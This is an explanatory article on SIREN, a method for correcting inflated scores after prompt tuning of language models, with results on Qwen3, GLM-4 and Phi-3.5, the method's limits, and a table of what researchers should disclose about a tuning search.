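For Qwen3, tuning comes out ahead under every method. For GLM-4, the highest score suggests a small gain, but the winning prompt scores below the default on held-out questions, so the gain may be due to luck. For Phi-3.5, SIREN gives a loss of 1.8 points because the other prompts on the shortlist pull the weighted average down, yet the winning prompt beats the default by about four points even on held-out questions. A team that relied on SIREN would reject a prompt that was probably better.

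An appendix to the paper separates the two issues by comparing each method with a target based on its own selection rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases. This comparison probably makes the highest score look too accurate, because it treats the candidates' scores on the full pool as their true scores and so can't detect luck in them. For ten equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 25% on the 1,251 math questions and a correlation of 0.6 between their scores, the usual formula gives an inflation of about 1.2 points in the highest score.

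### Limits of the guarantee

SIREN's mathematical guarantee requires a smooth selection rule, where a small change in the scores produces a small change in the weights. In practice, developers pick one winner outright. Near a tie, a single question can move all the weight from one candidate to another, and the interval formula does not account for this variation. When the researchers simulated outright selection between two candidates, the coverage of the 95% intervals dropped to 89.8% at some small gaps in quality. With smooth weights, it stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

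Changing the rule's setting can put nearly all the weight on the leader, which brings the estimate closer to what a team would deploy. But this makes the rule less smooth, so the guarantee is a good approximation only with a larger pool.

The guarantee also covers only the frozen shortlist. Another search might have produced better or worse candidates, and SIREN's interval doesn't account for that variation. The method therefore doesn't directly estimate either the winner's true score or procedure-level performance.

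To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated a search ten times with Qwen3-8B on the law questions, using five samples of tuning questions and two seeds for each. The winners averaged 35.2% on separate questions, and SIREN's estimate from one of the searches was 35.0%. The weighted rule from that search scored about half a point less than the average winner on the separate questions, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +1.9 points. That interval was too wide to establish that the two were equivalent within the one-point margin the researchers had set.

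They also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation, which took 20 complete searches. The winners averaged 32.4% on the outer test questions, and SIREN's average estimate was 32.7%. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and one subject, so they don't show that SIREN, which needs less computation, can generally replace nested cross-validation.

A team that wants to report the score of one winning prompt can more simply choose the winner using only the tuning questions, then score it once on the larger, separate pool. As with sample splitting, that score needs no correction, but a small tuning set may lead to a poor choice. The searches above had only 100 tuning questions, on which a score of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points. SIREN is more useful for a team that also wants to use the larger pool to make the choice and is willing to deploy according to the weights.

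### What to disclose

Few papers have reported enough information to judge a tuned score. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Only 10% reported the number of tuning trials and 14% described the search method, although 74% reported at least some of the best-performing settings.

Four facts are enough for a basic assessment. The examples in the table continue the case of the 20 prompts.

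| What to disclose | Example | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates tried, including abandoned ones | 20 prompts, all written before testing began | To estimate the inflation in the winning score |
| Data used to choose | 500 public benchmark questions | To check whether the reported score comes from the same questions |
| Selection rule | Highest score wins outright | To see whether the score describes the system on offer |
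| Score on questions not used for choosing | 78.0% on 500 other questions, standard error 1.9 points | To estimate the winning prompt's true score |

The count should include seeds and repeated runs if the team kept the best of them. The team should also state whether it used earlier results to guide later candidates, because doing so can make the inflation much larger than the formula predicts.

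The score on unused questions is the most valuable of the four, but it stays unbiased only if the team accepts the result. If the team writes more prompts because the score was disappointing, the reserved questions have become tuning data, and the next version needs new questions.

To claim that one tuning method is better than another, a team needs more than one winner per method. It should repeat each search several times with different tuning questions and report the winners' average score on unused questions. In the example, the winners' true scores vary by about 1.4 points between searches, so an average over five searches would still have a standard error of about 0.6 points from this variation alone.
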